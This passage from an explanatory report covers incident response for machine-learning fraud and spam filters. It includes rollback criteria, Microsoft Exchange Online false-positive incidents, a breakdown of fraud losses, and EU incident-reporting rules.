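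Successful appeals and a daily sample of blocked payments are better measures than total blocks for deciding whether to roll back the new model in the affected category. A model that works will block about 2,700 more payments a day there, so a limit on total blocks could trigger a rollback even though the model is working. Such a limit makes more sense in categories that the campaign hasn't reached. A rollback also reopens the gap that the attackers were exploiting, so the company should switch the one-time code back on at the same time.

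### False positives at Exchange Online

Filters in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, have wrongly blocked legitimate mail several times, including twice within days in April 2025. From 22 to 24 April, a machine-learning model marked legitimate emails with Adobe links as spam because, according to Microsoft, they resembled emails used in spam attacks (TechRadar, *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*).

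The false alarms also exposed private documents. At about the same time, Microsoft Defender XDR, a related security product, mistakenly flagged Adobe document links as malicious. ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files, said its users then uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made those analyses private to stop the leak.

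On 25 April, a model began marking mail from Gmail accounts as spam. Microsoft restored the earlier version on 1 May, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025). On Microsoft's forum, janakkhadka reported that one recipient received a message while another's copy was quarantined (*Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, 2025). This could happen if only some of Microsoft's servers were running the faulty model, but the report doesn't establish that.

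Checking clean accuracy separately for each sender and linked site would probably have caught both April faults. Gmail and Adobe are so common in legitimate mail that a test set should contain plenty of examples of each. An automatic rollback could also have shortened the Gmail failure. The earlier model worked and was available, but Microsoft didn't restore it for six days.

Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), traces the February 2026 failure to an updated rule for web addresses that was meant to identify more sophisticated spam and phishing. The rule began quarantining legitimate emails on 5 February, and Microsoft finished releasing them on 12 February, about seven and a half days later. *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that, while the incident was still open, Microsoft told customers its criteria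 kept changing because attackers had become better at avoiding detection.

According to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's preliminary post-incident report, a logic error led the system to flag thousands of legitimate web addresses, and further bugs delayed the rollback. A shadow test, in which the new version runs on live mail but only logs its decisions, is the check most likely to have caught the error. One day of shadow testing would probably have exposed it, while a stored test set might have missed it because legitimate emails contain new web addresses every day. Rehearsing the rollback might have found the other bugs before the rollback was needed.

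Five months earlier, in September 2025, Microsoft's *MO1148487* (2025) reported a similar failure, in which an anti-spam service wrongly flagged web addresses contained inside other addresses. The error affected more than 6,000 addresses, and administrators received false warnings that users had clicked on malicious links. The cause may have been different, but a company should add the legitimate inputs from every such failure to its permanent tests, as it does with known attacks.

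Filters can also do harm by delaying email. On 4 September 2026, an anti-spam model slowed email between Exchange Online and outside domains, according to Suped's *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026). A trial on a small share of traffic should therefore measure delivery times as well as errors.

In November 2026, a faulty update to the spam rules for Outlook.com, Microsoft's consumer email service, caused its servers to reject legitimate messages. Microsoft rolled back the update, but Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* notes that recipients had no way to find the rejected mail, and senders had to send it again. After the February failure, Microsoft could release mail from quarantine. A new rule or model is therefore safer if its first decisions are reversible. For email, this means quarantining messages, and for payments it may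 mean holding an order for an hour.

### Closing the incident

The payments company can stop requiring the one-time code across the affected category once fewer than about 139 frauds a day would get through without it. It should keep the incident open for longer, because chargebacks arrive late. If 10% of them arrive within a week, 139 frauds produce about 14 chargebacks in that time. Seven consecutive days with fewer than 14 chargebacks within a week of each day's payments would be reasonable evidence that the new model is working. Collecting that evidence takes two weeks, since the last day's payments also need a week.

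The company can then work out where it lost the most money. Suppose the campaign ran for 12 days before anyone detected it, the code started a day later and stopped 90% of the remaining frauds, and the new model took another two weeks. For simplicity, this example leaves out the change in how the company counts tiny purchases.

| Illustrative stage | Days | Frauds let through per day | Fraud loss |
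|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the campaign to detection | 12 | 2,700 | $3,240,000 |
| Detection to containment | 1 | 2,700 | $270,000 |
| Containment to release of the new model | 14 | 270 | $378,000 |

More than 80% of the loss came before detection. Detecting the campaign a day sooner would have saved $270,000, whereas releasing the model a day sooner would have saved at most $39,500 ($27,000 in fraud and $12,500 from customers who gave up when asked for a code). This company should therefore spend more on monitoring its slices than on faster training. It also has to measure detection time from the first fraudulent payment that investigators can find, because counting from the first alert would leave out the period when most of the loss occurred.

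The incident record should allow someone else to repeat the investigation and the release. It should include the versions of the model, rules and thresholds in use on each day, the altered inputs with their originals where the company has them, and the labels that were still uncertain when training began. It should also include the results of every gate, with the reasons for any that managers overrode. A list of wrongly blocked customers is useful for compensating them and for testing the next model.

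Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also report any serious incident to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union has since postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the rules for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty will probably have little effect before those rules apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

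Most fraud filters should fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, even after those rules take effect. As adopted in 2024, Annex III of the Act covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The exemption may not help a company that also uses its fraud score to set credit limits, and any company relying on it should check the amended annex. Spam filters and malware scanners aren't on the 2024 list.

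Other EU laws are more likely to apply to an evasion incident today. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and payment companies to report major technology and payment-security incidents to their financial supervisor. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a personal data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A false positive can also lead to a breach, for instance if employees upload wrongly flagged customer files to a public scanning service.
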